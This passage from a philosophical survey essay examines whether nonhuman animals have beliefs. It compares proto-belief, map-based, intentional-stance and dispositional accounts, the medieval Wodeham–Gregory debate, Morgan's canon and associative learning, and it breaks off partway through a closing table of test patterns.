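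An animal could have connected reasons without this ability. For example, a chimpanzee that wants food which a dominant rival may have seen might wait for the rival to leave, approach by another route or give up, depending on what the rival can see and how hungry the chimpanzee is. Its reasons are connected because a change in any of these facts changes what it does. But it might be unable to use the same pattern of reasoning on a mechanical puzzle. Hurley's earlier paper *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) suggests that the boundary could also depend on symbols, so that an animal might choose sensibly between tokens that stand for food but not between the foods themselves.

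People have a similar limit, and nobody concludes from it that they lack beliefs. A market trader may add up prices quickly at her stall but fail the same sums in a classroom. If an animal can use its information in fewer situations than she can, and can connect less of it, that is a better reason to say that the animal can do less with its beliefs than to say that it has none.

Kim Sterelny accepts that there is a large space between full agents and creatures that merely respond to stimuli by habit. But in *Charting control-space*, Sterelny doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for mapping it. Asking how far an animal has reasons may be like asking how far a bat's hearing is a kind of sight. Such a map depends on how far these everyday categories are meant to pick out the causes at work inside a mind, a question Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses in his reply to Hurley,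 *Folk Psychology Under Stress* (2003).

### Ducks that estimate

Most of these proposals make the animal's state sound like an early version of belief, but *Brutes believe not* (1988) opposes this view. It assumes that believing involves practical reasoning that takes account of meanings. It disputes the argument that some animals must reason this way because evolution connects them with us, claiming that evolution does not work mainly through continuities. According to the paper, even closely related species get by with very different "tricks", and these are a better guide to whether an animal believes than the physiology it shares with its relatives.

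Flies obviously have no beliefs, while chimpanzees appear to have belief-like states, which the paper calls proto-beliefs. The paper also argues that we should compare most animals with flies rather than with chimpanzees, because what goes on inside them differs markedly from what goes on in a person who believes something. Ducks, for example, can estimate how many objects there are, but their estimates are much more closely connected with perception than counting is. The paper concludes that ducks have no beliefs about number.

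Estimating is less precise than counting. Someone who counts can tell 22 coins from 23, while someone who glances at two piles that size probably cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jacob Beck has used pigeons' ability to compare quantities to argue for nonconceptual content. But people also form beliefs by estimating. A teacher who looks round a hall and judges that there are about forty children in it believes this, though she has not counted them. So the duck's use of estimation does not show that it has no belief about number. There would be more reason to doubt that it has one if it could do nothing with its estimate once the objects were out of sight.

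The evolutionary argument also proves less than it seems to. If related species can work in very different ways, then a chimpanzee's relatedness to humans does not show whether it has beliefs, and neither does a duck's.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it represents | What it can combine with | What it lacks | What it is meant to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummett's proto-thought | Positions, movements, materials and familiar kinds of thing | Perception and action at the time | Thoughts unconnected with present activity, and general thoughts such as "all dogs are hairy" | A pony crossing a cattle grid |
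| Bermúdez's proto-logic | States of affairs, including presence and absence | Other such states, through contraries and causes | Negation that can apply to any thought | Reasoning without language |
| Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representation | A fact and what to do about it | Little or nothing in the simplest cases | A description that the animal can use for other goals | Chicks coming to a hen's food call |
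| Gendler's alief | How something appears, with a feeling and an impulse | Whatever association connects with it | Adjustment to what the subject knows | Fear on a walkway that the visitor believes is safe |
| Hurley's island of practical rationality | Facts that bear on action in one kind of situation | Other reasons in the same kind of situation | Transfer to other situations | Skill with rivals but not with puzzles of the same form |

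### A separate kind of state, or belief with poorer content?

One could object that this new vocabulary is unnecessary. We say that the three-year-old who expects Uncle Bob has a belief, not a proto-belief, even though its content is poorer than that of an adult's belief. The dog on the path may also have a belief, with even poorer content.

The objection is strong against Dummett and Hurley. A driver can use the same wordless judgment of a gap to overtake or to hold back, depending on whether she is in a hurry. So her judgment combines with what she wants to guide her action, as a belief does. If the dog's judgment about its attackers works the same way, it lacks only richer content and a wider range of uses. Bermúdez's monkey is similar, since nothing in his account stops it from using its conclusion about the leopard for different purposes.

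This argument is much weaker against Millikan. As she describes it, the chick's state has a different function from a belief because it already includes what to do. Richer content would not change that. A call that specified the kind of food and its exact distance would still only bring the chick running. The same is true of aliefs if Gendler is right that the impulse to act is part of the state.

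Researchers could observe this difference by keeping the animal's information the same, changing what it wants, and seeing whether it puts the old information to a new use without further training. Feeding the chick and seeing whether it stays where it is when the hen calls would not be enough, because hunger might simply switch the response on and off. A better test would give the chick a reason to avoid food. Suppose it learns, at times when no hen is calling, that aggressive birds gather wherever there is food. Later, when it is full, it hears the call. If it moves away the first time this happens, it has combined the call's information about where food is with something it learned separately, and used the result for a purpose the call never served. If it runs to the hen or does nothing, Millikan's description is enough to explain its behavior. The call must not have been followed by pecking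 during training, or the chick might only have learned a new response to the sound.

Starzak and Newen's maze rats seemed to represent food, place and time separately, which would meet part of the standard for belief. But the rats wanted food in every case, so the experiment did not show whether they could use what they knew for any other purpose.

Researchers could also test for the limits that Dummett and Hurley describe. For Dummett's, they could let an animal discover something it has no immediate use for, such as where water is when it is not thirsty, and see whether it goes there once it is thirsty. For Hurley's, they could give the animal a problem of the same form as one it has solved, but in a different setting. An animal that failed either test but could still use its information for new purposes would be better described as having beliefs with a narrow range than as having a separate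 kind of state.

Someone who thinks animals have a separate kind of state might reply that two creatures could pass all these tests by different means. A duck might estimate a number, for example, while a person reaches the same number by counting. But differences like this usually lead to different mistakes, and the duck's estimates should become less reliable as the numbers grow. If the two creatures made the same mistakes in every situation, we could tell them apart only by studying their brains. Whether that difference should stop us from calling the duck's state a belief depends on whether we use "belief" to mean a mechanism or what the mechanism enables an animal to do.

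## The view that many animals have beliefs

If a state counts as a belief because of what it enables an animal to do, there is an argument that many animals have beliefs. We ordinarily explain what people do by what they believe and want, and a belief is whatever state plays the role that beliefs have in these explanations. If some state in a dog plays the same role, the dog has a belief too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the argument from common-sense functionalism and credits it to Fodor, Carruthers and Stich, though Stich also doubted that anyone could say what a dog believes.

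The argument leaves open how much of the role of a belief a state must fill to count as one. If it need fill very little, frogs and thermostats will have beliefs, and the claim that dogs have them will no longer be interesting. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* observes that people readily credit animals with beliefs, although the nature of these states remains unclear. Philosophers who defend animal belief have tried to clarify it in several ways, and each attempt has to answer the objection that its standard for belief is too low.

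### Information with many uses

If you know only that Harry believes the sun is shining, you can't predict what he will do. He may go to the beach because he wants a tan, or stay at home because he is worried about skin cancer. Starzak and Newen contrast Harry with ants that carry dead nestmates out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid sets off this behaviour, so anyone who knows that an ant has registered the smell can predict more or less what it will do next.

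Harry's belief is *decoupled* from any particular action. Starzak and Newen take this idea from Sterelny, who wrote that beliefs are "relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none". Their own account has three criteria:

- **Decoupling and combination.** The animal has states that carry information, are sufficiently separate from its wants, and can combine with other information and with different wants.
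- **Structure.** These states have parts, which typically stand for objects, properties or substances.
- **Response to evidence.** The animal is sensitive to new information, groups together information about the same object or kind of situation, and adjusts its states when the evidence changes.

The behavioural sign of such states is flexibility, especially the use of learned information in new kinds of behaviour. An experimenter can look for this before knowing exactly what the animal believes.

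Learning alone is not enough for belief. When a predator approaches its nest on foot, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. Plovers can learn that a particular person who has come near the nest without attacking it is harmless. But once a plover near its nest has classed something as a predator, the display is its only response. Learning changes which animals set off the display but gives the plover no new way to use the information, so Starzak and Newen treat its state as one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

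Supporters of this view think the rats that learned when and where to find chocolate in the eight-arm maze are better candidates for having beliefs. These rats update what they expect based on what they find. Rats can also treat one maze as two independent systems of three arms each, while ignoring the two arms left over.

Starzak and Newen argue that mere know-how, like a pianist's ability to play a tune without thinking about the notes, would not explain how the rats combine information about food with different times and places. They also cite experiments in which some rats found their way by landmarks while others relied on a rigid routine, with a different part of the brain responsible for each. These experiments show that rats can store where things are, but not that the rats in the chocolate experiment did so.

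Unlike those rats, which wanted food every time, scrub jays seem to use the same information for more than one purpose. They hide both worms and peanuts, and once enough time has passed for the worms to go bad, they fly to the peanuts instead. A jay that noticed a rival watching while it hid food will later move the food, so it uses its information about where the food is both to eat and to prevent theft. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), the university's announcement of Starzak and Newen's work, includes scrub jays among the animals that have beliefs. Starzak and Newen are more careful in the paper itself. They concede that such memories might serve only a few kinds of behaviour, and they call states with this limited flexibility "belief-like".

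Starzak and Newen give the same kind of answer to the complaint that their standard is too low. They agree that it would be big news if frogs had beliefs, and that nobody should be able to reach that conclusion by redefining the word. But they deny that there is a sharp line between belief and its absence. On their account, a state is more belief-like the more flexible it is, and one animal can have states that differ in this respect. A vervet monkey's representation of an eagle, a snake or a leopard is closely tied to a particular way of escaping, but the monkey can use what it knows about social relations in many ways. Frogs' states are therefore much less belief-like than jays'. The account also implies that there will often be no yes-or-no answer to whether a given animal believes something, which Starzak and Newen consider an advantage.

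### Sentences in the head

Starzak and Newen do not say what form an animal's information must take, but defenders of a language of thought do. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, proposes that an animal has beliefs if at least some of its mental representations have a language-like structure and it forms, stores and updates those representations in ways similar to how humans do so with beliefs.

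The abstract cites experiments on logical inference, mainly with birds and primates, as evidence for language-like structure in animals. It also cites "tentative evidence" of abstract representation in bees. Bumblebees can recognise by touch an object they know by sight, and honeybees can place zero in order with other numbers. The bumblebees must have a representation that is not tied to one sense, but such a representation need not have parts like those of a sentence.

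Many neuroscientists have doubted that a brain could contain a language of thought. In the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026), Nina Kazanina replies that researchers have already found its critical ingredients in rodents and other animals, in cells that deal with navigation and number. Jean-Rémy Hochmann argues in the same volume that human infants represent relations between things in a map-like way, and begin to represent them in a language-like way only when they learn words for those relations. If he is right, most animals probably don't represent relations in a language-like way, since they never learn such words.

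The abstract's condition on forming and updating beliefs leads to less familiar predictions. People often value something more because they worked hard for it, and think less of an option after turning it down. Psychologists explain such changes by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. Researchers have reported both effects in several other species. The second can be misleading, however, because a monkey that turns down a blue sweet and keeps avoiding blue ones may have liked blue slightly less from the start, rather than changed its attitude.

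The abstract also cites false-belief tasks, in which an animal has to anticipate what another will do because of a mistaken belief. Psychologists disagree about whether success shows that the animal understands beliefs. But the abstract points out that success would be excellent evidence that the animal *has* beliefs, for instance about what the other can see or how it will behave.

Both conditions have several parts, and an animal could meet some without the others. It might be able to recombine its representations but draw few inferences from them, or store information as people do but show no sign of dissonance. According to the abstract, the lower limit of belief should therefore be fuzzy, with many species clearly above it and others on the borderline. The reason given is that belief is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and not just in how people classify things. The idea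 seems to be that such a kind typically has a cluster of features, and that cases near its edge have only some of them.

This account is less open than most to the objection that it attributes belief too widely, because nothing in a thermostat resembles a sentence or changes as human beliefs do. But because it measures animals against humans, it may exclude creatures that have beliefs but work differently, a problem the philosopher Ned Block called chauvinism. The abstract argues that it is reasonable to start with humans because they provide our best understanding of the kind, and that research on animals may later lead us to describe the kind more broadly.

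This is a good reason to look first for human-like features, but a weaker reason to conclude that an animal without them has no beliefs. Suppose we found that a jay remembers its hiding places in a form quite unlike a sentence, yet uses the information as flexibly as we had thought. We could conclude that the jay has no beliefs, or that sentence-like structure is a feature of human belief but not of belief in general.

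### Can an animal believe a map?

The jay's information most likely takes the form of a map. *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp 2018) rejects the assumption, common among philosophers, that every representation is like either a picture or a sentence and that only sentences have the structure needed for reasoning. For example, one can arrange a limited stock of markers into indefinitely many seating charts, and the markers and their positions together determine what each chart represents. Anyone who can make a chart with Anna to the left of Ben can also make one with Ben to the left of Anna.

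A map can also be true or false, although people usually judge it for a particular purpose and may consider only part of it. In one common sense, a proposition divides the possibilities into those that fit it and those that don't. Maps have propositional content in this sense, but pictures do too, so Camp thinks that having such content tells us little about how maps work.

Sentences typically work by predication. In "Ben is by the window", the name fills a gap in the predicate "is by the window", and the result is true or false. The name and the predicate have different roles, and the whole sentence can be part of a longer one, such as "If Ben is by the window, he is cold". Camp agrees with the philosopher Michael Rescorla that maps do not work by predication, though for somewhat different reasons.

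The difference affects what maps and sentences can express. Moving Anna's marker across the seating chart changes her position relative to everyone else at once, whereas a list of sentences would need many corrections. But an ordinary chart cannot show that *either* Anna or Carl is next to Ben without showing which. An animal that thought only in maps like this might be very good at finding its way but unable to represent that food is in one of two places.

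Camp's paper concerns physical maps and leaves their implications for minds to other work. Whether an animal can believe what a map in its head represents depends on what belief requires. A rat with such a map might be wrong about which arm of a maze holds food, and it might use the map to reach that arm when hungry or avoid it when a rival is there. Its state would then be false and would combine with what it wants to guide its action, which is all that the ordinary notion of belief seems to require. *Mapping content* argues instead that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate are probably non-conceptual, and unlike beliefs and desires, because they seem to have a different structure. But this difference rules out belief only if beliefs must have a conceptual structure. Starzak and Newen leave open whether the simplest beliefs do, so they could accept the difference and still call the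 rat's state a belief.

Another practical worry about maps is that a map of hiding places cannot record that worms go bad, yet the jay has to combine the two. If only a sentence-like format could combine such different information, the jay would need one. Iwan Williams, in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology volume, argues that it does not, because several special-purpose systems could share the same concept. For example, a jay might use its concept of a worm both to mark a place on its map and to store what it has learned about how long food lasts.

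### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's account does not depend on whether the jay's head contains maps or sentences. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that he thinks we can predict what a computer will do by treating it as something designed for certain functions. With animals, he thinks it works better to take the "intentional stance", which means treating the animal as a rational agent with beliefs relevant to its goals. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stich quotes him as saying that anything whose behaviour we can predict most efficiently in this way is an intentional system, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. A dog easily qualifies, because if you assume that it wants the ball and believes the ball is behind the shed, you can predict that it will go round the shed by whichever side is open, without knowing anything about its brain.

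A thermostat also seems to qualify, which has led many people to dismiss the account as too generous. Dennett replies that nothing without a good deal of complexity could be an intentional system "of any interest". Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks this concedes too much, since it still counts a thermostat as an intentional system, though a dull one, and he wants to deny that it is one at all.

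Bennett's "unity condition" allows us to explain an animal's behavior by its beliefs and wants only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He requires this because chemistry could in principle explain each movement taken separately. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. The same stimulus always leads to the same response, so a belief about food adds nothing to the explanation. Another animal might dig, climb, chase or wait, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. Its situations may have nothing in common except that in each it can do something to get food.

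This account leaves no room for mistakes, because an animal that digs in the wrong place is not in a situation where digging will get it food. Bennett therefore requires only that the situation be relevantly similar to ones in which the animal could get food. He accepts that this makes belief a matter of degree, but he adds that some things, such as the thermostat, are too low on the scale to have beliefs at all.

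The condition can also help to decide what an animal believes. When a monkey gives a leopard call, it may want the others to think a leopard is nearby, or only to climb a tree. Suppose the others can respond to news of a leopard in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever any of these would be useful, even if climbing would not. Then we can explain what its calls have in common only by mentioning the news about the leopard.

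Bennett's test closely resembles Starzak and Newen's, since both require many kinds of behaviour with a common explanation. But he disagrees with them about what passing the test shows. Starzak and Newen treat flexible behaviour as evidence of inner states with a certain organisation, so the behaviour could in principle mislead us. For Dennett and Bennett, whether an animal has a belief depends on the pattern in what it does and would do. If that pattern doesn't settle whether the animal believes one thing or another, they deny that any hidden fact does.

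### Dispositions and states of affairs

Schwitzgebel also explains belief without appealing to a particular kind of inner representation. On his dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways people associate with believing it. A talk in the European Congress of Analytic Philosophy's *ECAP12* (2026) programme describes this account as a challenge to representationalist views, but argues that it has its own problems. Malcolm's dog has many of the relevant dispositions. It barks up the oak, and it would presumably be startled if the cat came down the maple. It has no disposition to say where the cat is, so it fits the human pattern only in part.

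A dispositional account can answer the complaint that it attributes belief too easily, because a thermostat fits hardly any of this pattern. The answer depends partly on including feelings among the dispositions, so evidence about consciousness has some bearing on whether a creature has beliefs. A creature that behaved like a dog but felt nothing would fit the pattern less well, though perhaps still well enough to count as having beliefs.

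The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus had a different dispositional account. (She is not the Marcus who argues that human and animal belief are different states.) Olsson, in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, notes that she rejected the standard accounts of propositional attitudes. She held that believing relates the believer to a state of affairs, actual or not, and that to believe something is so is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's wants and circumstances.

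On this view, Malcolm's dog has a belief that relates it directly to the world, not through a sentence. *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (Richard, 2013) defends Marcus's claim that the objects of belief are not, in an important sense, the things that are true or false. Richard suggests that the objects of belief are states of affairs made up of objects and properties themselves. The dog's belief would then concern that cat's being up that tree. Since the oak is the oldest tree in sight, it no longer matters which description the dog would use, though the dog is still mistaken because the cat is somewhere else.

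Barcan Marcus's account also gives speech a smaller role in human belief. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) reports that she considered views centred on internal representations inadequate. It suggests asking whether the patient genuinely believes what she says, rather than whether a delusion is a belief. If saying something is only one way of acting as if it were so, a patient who says that her food is poisoned but eats it anyway gives us reason to doubt that she believes it. A dog cannot speak, but its other behaviour can still be evidence of belief.

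One could object that a sunflower also acts as if the sun were in a certain direction. Barcan Marcus's *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* lists some generally accepted conditions for belief that help answer this objection. Believers can acquire, replace and abandon beliefs, and beliefs explain action together with desires, needs and other circumstances. A sunflower has needs in some sense, but its turning does not vary with desires. This reply is much weaker, however, if any biological need is enough.

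Barcan Marcus's account has more trouble with an animal that recognises the same thing in two ways. Suppose a dog greets its owner warmly at the door but growls at him when he comes home in a motorcycle helmet. It seems disposed to act as if he were friendly and also as if he were dangerous. If a belief is only a relation to the man and a property, the dog appears to have contradictory beliefs about him. A more natural explanation is that the dog recognises him by his face and takes him for a stranger when the helmet hides it. But that explanation relies on how the dog represents him, which Barcan Marcus wanted to do without. She could reply that the helmet changes the dog's circumstances and therefore its dispositions, but we would still need to explain why a helmet makes such a difference.

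### The honeybee

These accounts mostly agree about dogs and apes, but they disagree about the honeybee. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance, which indicates where the nectar is relative to the sun. Bees have a built-in mechanism for tracking the sun, but they have to learn how the sun moves across the sky where they live. The forager also has to remember the nectar's direction for many minutes and update the angle between that direction and the sun before it dances.

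Starzak and Newen describe the bee's behaviour as rather simple but still think that "belief" adequately describes the state behind it. The state has separate parts for the direction, location and richness of the source, and it depends on learning. The forager can use it both to dance and to fly back to the flowers, which is more than the plover can do with its information about predators. But both uses serve to collect food, and Starzak and Newen accept that bees use information less flexibly than jays or rats. Millikan, by contrast, classed the bee's state with the hen's food call.

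For a defender of the language of thought, the bee is at best a borderline case of an animal with beliefs. A map could represent a direction and a distance from the hive, and nothing about the dance shows that the bee can negate or generalise what it represents. The experiments on touch and on zero suggest that bees have some abstract representations, but *The Lower Bounds of Belief* does not claim that these are enough.

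Dennett can readily count the bee as an intentional system, since assuming that it wants nectar and has information about where to find it helps predict where it will fly. Bennett's condition is harder to meet. If every bee that followed a dance flew in the direction indicated, a rule connecting the dance to the flight would be enough. Bees reportedly ignore a dance that points to a place where they have found a large body of water, which counts against such a simple rule. But this is only one exception, and one could add it to the rule without mentioning belief.

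Barcan Marcus's account seems to support the view that bees have beliefs, since a bee acts as if there were nectar in a certain place and can stop doing so when the flowers are empty. On Schwitzgebel's account, a bee fits the human pattern much less well than a dog does, and the size of the difference depends partly on whether bees feel anything.

New evidence about bees would therefore matter more to some of these accounts than to others. Suppose a bee learned that spiders had moved into a patch of flowers, then used a dance pointing to that patch to choose a safer route to a different place. Starzak and Newen would have reason to call the bee's state more belief-like, and Bennett would have a better reason to mention beliefs at all. A defender of the language of thought would still want to know whether the bee's representation was structured like a sentence or like a map.

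## When behaviour calls for a judgment to explain it

To settle what a honeybee believes, we first have to decide how much we can infer about its mind from its behaviour. Two fourteenth-century theologians, Adam Wodeham and Gregory of Rimini, argued about this, and psychologists still disagree about it in similar ways.

### Wodeham's ship

The dispute grew out of a puzzle about illusions. To passengers on a moving ship, the trees on the shore can seem to move. Wodeham blamed the intellect for this mistake, not the eyes. Alma explains the reasoning, which came from Wodeham's teacher Ockham, in *The problem of erring animals*. A passenger correctly sees that a tree is eight metres away, then four, then two. She goes wrong when she concludes that the tree is moving, because the distance would shrink just as much if only the ship moved.

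Wodeham saw that animals pose a problem for this account. If a ship were heading for the trees, he wrote, animals on board would run away as if from something terrifying. In *The Ascription of Judgments and the Problem of Anthropomorphism*, Oelze uses a dog as the example. The dog seems to make the same mistake as the passenger, but on the common view of the time it lacked the intellect that this mistake would require.

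Wodeham answered that the dog sees the trees, but that we can only guess from its movements whether it also judges that they are moving. If those movements were enough to establish judgment, we would also have to credit animals with practical reason, the ability to judge what to pursue and what to avoid. In that case, he wrote, "I do not see why they should not be called rational animals". He preferred to say that the dog has a simple apprehension of something harmful, without combining it with anything else, and flees at once by natural instinct. Ockham had been willing to call the animal's perception a judgment, but Wodeham thought this merely used the word in a different sense.

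Wodeham's warning about rational animals is a weak objection. Granting judgment to dogs would have upset the medieval classification of animals, but that is not evidence about whether dogs judge. Gregory replied that people could call animals rational if they liked, "because words are arbitrary", but he still held that humans are rational in the proper sense, since they also judge about universals and things beyond the senses, and reason from those judgments. Wodeham's doubt about what anyone can know is more serious, but it applies equally to his own view. If we cannot tell from the dog's movements that it judges, we also cannot tell from them that it acts from instinct alone.

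### Gregory's bread

Gregory agreed that nobody knows for certain what goes on in an animal. But he thought behaviour could make one answer more probable than another.

In Gregory's first example, an animal sees a piece of bread and goes to it, but at another time it sees the same thing and stays where it is. He argued that if the sight of bread triggered approach by instinct, the animal would approach every time. Something else must make the difference, and he took this to be a judgment about whether the bread is useful.

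He also described an animal that wants something sweet, sees a thing of a certain colour and goes to it. The animal cannot see sweetness, so Gregory concluded that it judges the thing to be sweet. If it tastes the thing and finds it is not sweet, it leaves. He added that some animals can learn from a teacher, which he thought they could not do without cognition that puts one thing together with another. He did not mean that animals form sentences in their minds. Perler suggests that they form a complex like "This-white-sweet-useful", joining features without predicating one of another.

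Wodeham explained varied behaviour in two ways without appealing to judgment. Oelze presents these explanations as replies to Gregory, though they come from the same passage as the ship example, which Gregory was attacking.

Wodeham's first explanation was memory. If one dog runs from a stick and another fetches it, the first may remember a beating and the second a game. As Oelze points out, this explains why two dogs differ, but it explains less well why a single animal takes bread in the morning, refuses it at noon and takes it again in the evening. The animal's memories of bread are unlikely to have changed twice in a day.

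Wodeham also observed that people do many things without judging first. A man scratches his head when it itches, and he may rub his beard with as little thought. People often like a thing as soon as they apprehend it, and Wodeham asked why an animal should need more than that to want something. Oelze suggests that just as the man scratches only when he itches, an animal may go to the bread when it is hungry and ignore it when it is full, without judging first.

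Wodeham's argument about the bread is stronger, because hunger alone could explain the difference. A street lamp on a timer may come on in the dark at nine in the evening and stay off in the same dark at three in the morning without making any judgment. Perler answers on Gregory's behalf that even a full animal can judge bread useful, for instance for its young. That would be a better example than the one Gregory gave, but a separate urge to feed the young might explain it too.

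The colour is harder for Wodeham to explain, because the animal acts on a sweetness that it is not sensing, and it can be wrong. He could say that the colour calls up the memory of a past pleasure. Alma asks why a perception joined to a memory is not already the kind of combination Wodeham denied to animals. Wodeham held that the two occur together without the animal composing them into one content. One man might think of honey whenever he sees something yellow, while another thinks that the yellow stuff in front of him *is* sweet. Both may reach for it, but only the second has taken something to be so.

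Perler thinks that learning from mistakes supports Gregory's view, since an animal with a fixed inner programme could not stop trusting the colour. But a learned connection between colour and sweetness could also weaken when the sweetness does not follow. So Wodeham can explain all these cases without appealing to judgment. To conclude that animals do not judge, he would have needed a rule for choosing between two explanations that both fit the behaviour.

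### Morgan's canon

In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for interpreting animal behaviour. Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, we may never attribute what an animal does to a "higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one "which stands lower in the psychological scale".

Morgan illustrated his canon with his fox terrier Tony, who used to let himself out of the garden by putting his head under the latch of the gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the canon, Tony first lifted the latch by accident, and this became a habit. A visitor might have thought that Tony understood the latch, but a dog can acquire such a habit without understanding how a latch holds a gate shut.

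One reason to adopt the canon is that people see minds very readily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent film of moving geometric shapes without faces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the viewers could not help making up a story about what the shapes were trying to do. Psychologists use the word "anthropomorphism" for crediting animals with human characteristics, and they usually mean that it is a mistake. The canon guards against this mistake by requiring researchers to first rule out explanations that credit the animal with less mental sophistication.

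Morgan also argued from evolution. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, identify two assumptions behind this argument: an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. The argument then seems to be that if the lower faculty already accounts for what the animal does, the higher one would have brought no advantage and so would not have evolved. This is reasonable when applied to everything an animal does in its life, but not to a single action, because a dog might lift latches out of habit and still need some higher faculty to deal with other dogs. Clatterbuck and Sober aim mainly to show where the argument belongs in Morgan's thought, not to defend it.

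The canon is easiest to defend as practical advice. Nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish, can learn by association. When researchers know that a species learns this way, they should check whether such learning explains a result before crediting the animal with anything more.

### "Higher" does not mean "less simple"

Morgan denied that his canon was a case of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, though many psychologists treat it as one. Thomas (1998) shows in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* that Morgan considered the objection that his rule might be "shutting our eyes to the simplest explanation" and replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". For example, it is simpler to say that Tony knew how the gate worked than to trace a history of accidents and repetitions.

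*Parsimony and models of animal minds*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober, makes this difference more exact. Statisticians often measure a model's complexity by its number of adjustable parameters, the quantities set to make the model fit the data. One reason to prefer fewer parameters is that a model with many can fit old data perfectly and then predict new data badly. The canon is a preference about *kinds* of parameters, so it can conflict with the preference for fewer. Suppose that twenty separate habits explain what an animal does in twenty situations, and that one belief would explain all of it. The canon favours the habits, while a count of parameters may well favour the belief.

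Biologists use another kind of simplicity when they prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young, and humans do so out of empathy, so one might infer that their common ancestor felt empathy and that chimpanzees do too. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, accepts that the human case makes empathy in the common ancestor more likely, but denies that it makes empathy highly probable in either the ancestor or chimpanzees.

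Sober also distinguishes withholding judgment about whether an animal has a higher faculty from denying that it does. Morgan meant his canon as a rule of denial. But if a lower faculty would be enough to explain an action, that by itself justifies only withholding judgment, just as living close enough to walk to work doesn't show that a man has no car.

### The mistake of denying too much

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to accept that animals and humans might share a characteristic. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argued in 2014 that wrongly denying an animal a human capacity is as much an error as wrongly granting it one, and that researchers have no reason to fear one error more than the other. The conference abstract *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan’s Canons*, citing Sober, notes that Morgan's own approach introduces a bias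 towards the first error, missing what is really there.

Tests can also miss an ability because they suit humans better than the animal. In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly puts a mark on an animal's forehead and watches whether it investigates the mark in front of a mirror. Dogs fail this test. But when given urine samples, dogs spent less time sniffing their own than those of other dogs, which suggests that they can recognise themselves by smell.

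We can also deny animals too much by overestimating humans and then judging animals by that standard, a combination of mistakes that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". For example, some psychologists say that an animal remembers a past event only if it can replay the event in its mind, although human memory is itself partly invention. Wodeham's example of the scratching man helps correct this mistake because it is a reminder of how much people do without deliberating.

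The two errors may not be equally common. People who see intentions in moving triangles will probably overestimate a dog's mental abilities on first impression, and a psychologist who has learned to distrust such impressions may underestimate them. But we can't infer from these tendencies which mistake someone has made about a particular dog.

### How association can imitate reasoning

In associative learning, an animal forms links between events that occur together, or between an action and its result. This can produce behaviour that looks like the product of reasoning.

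Suppose a light repeatedly comes on shortly before a rat gets food, until the rat runs to the feeder whenever it sees the light. Then a tone sounds along with the light, and the food still comes. Finally the tone sounds alone, and the rat ignores it. The rat seems to have reasoned that the tone added nothing because the light was already a good sign of food.

A formula that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 gives the same result without any reasoning. In a simplified form, it is:

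change in a cue's link = *k* × (what happens − what all the present cues together lead the rat to expect)

Let food count as 100 and let *k* be one half.

1. **Light, then food.** The light's link starts at 0 and rises to 50, then 75, then 87.5, and eventually almost to 100.
2. **Light and tone, then food.** The light alone already produces an expectation of almost 100. The difference is almost 0, so the tone's link stays near 0.
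3. **Tone alone.** The rat expects almost nothing and does not go to the feeder.

If the rat had experienced the light and tone together from the start, the difference on the first trial would have been 100. Each link would have gained 50, and the tone alone would later have had some effect. Psychologists call the failure to learn about the tone "blocking". Leon Kamin demonstrated it in rats in the 1960s, using electric shocks instead of food.

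The same formula applies to Gregory's animal and its yellow food. If the link between yellow and sweetness starts at 100, one yellow thing that is not sweet lowers it to 50, and a second lowers it to 25. The animal stops relying on the colour without judging that it made a mistake.

But associative explanations can become too flexible. The simple formula changes only the links of cues that are present, so it cannot explain how a rat learns something new about the tone while seeing only the light. Some theorists have changed the formula to cover absent cues too. If researchers can add any link they need after seeing the result, no behaviour could count against an associative explanation.

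The debate over whether reasoning or association explains animal behaviour has produced few generally accepted results. In *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, Beckers and colleagues argue that general principles, such as Morgan's canon or a preference for predicting results over explaining them afterwards, will not change this. They call instead for careful analysis of the rival positions. They seem right about the debate as a whole, but in any single experiment it still helps to write down, before the animal acts, what each explanation predicts.

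### Telling the explanations apart

A usable rule is to credit an animal with a judgment when it acts appropriately on its information the first time a situation arises, and no learned association it could already have formed would have produced the same action. The first occasion matters because rewards can teach an animal almost any response after that. Three patterns of behaviour are especially informative.

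| Pattern | Example | What simple learned links predict | What else to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new cues | The honeybees that went from matching colours to matching smells | Choice at random, since the smells do not resemble the colours | A mechanism that only compares the present stimulus with the last one |
| Combination of separately learned facts | An animal finds its usual way to food blocked and joins two paths that it has walked only on separate days | A return to the old route, or trial and error | The sight or smell of the food drawing it along |
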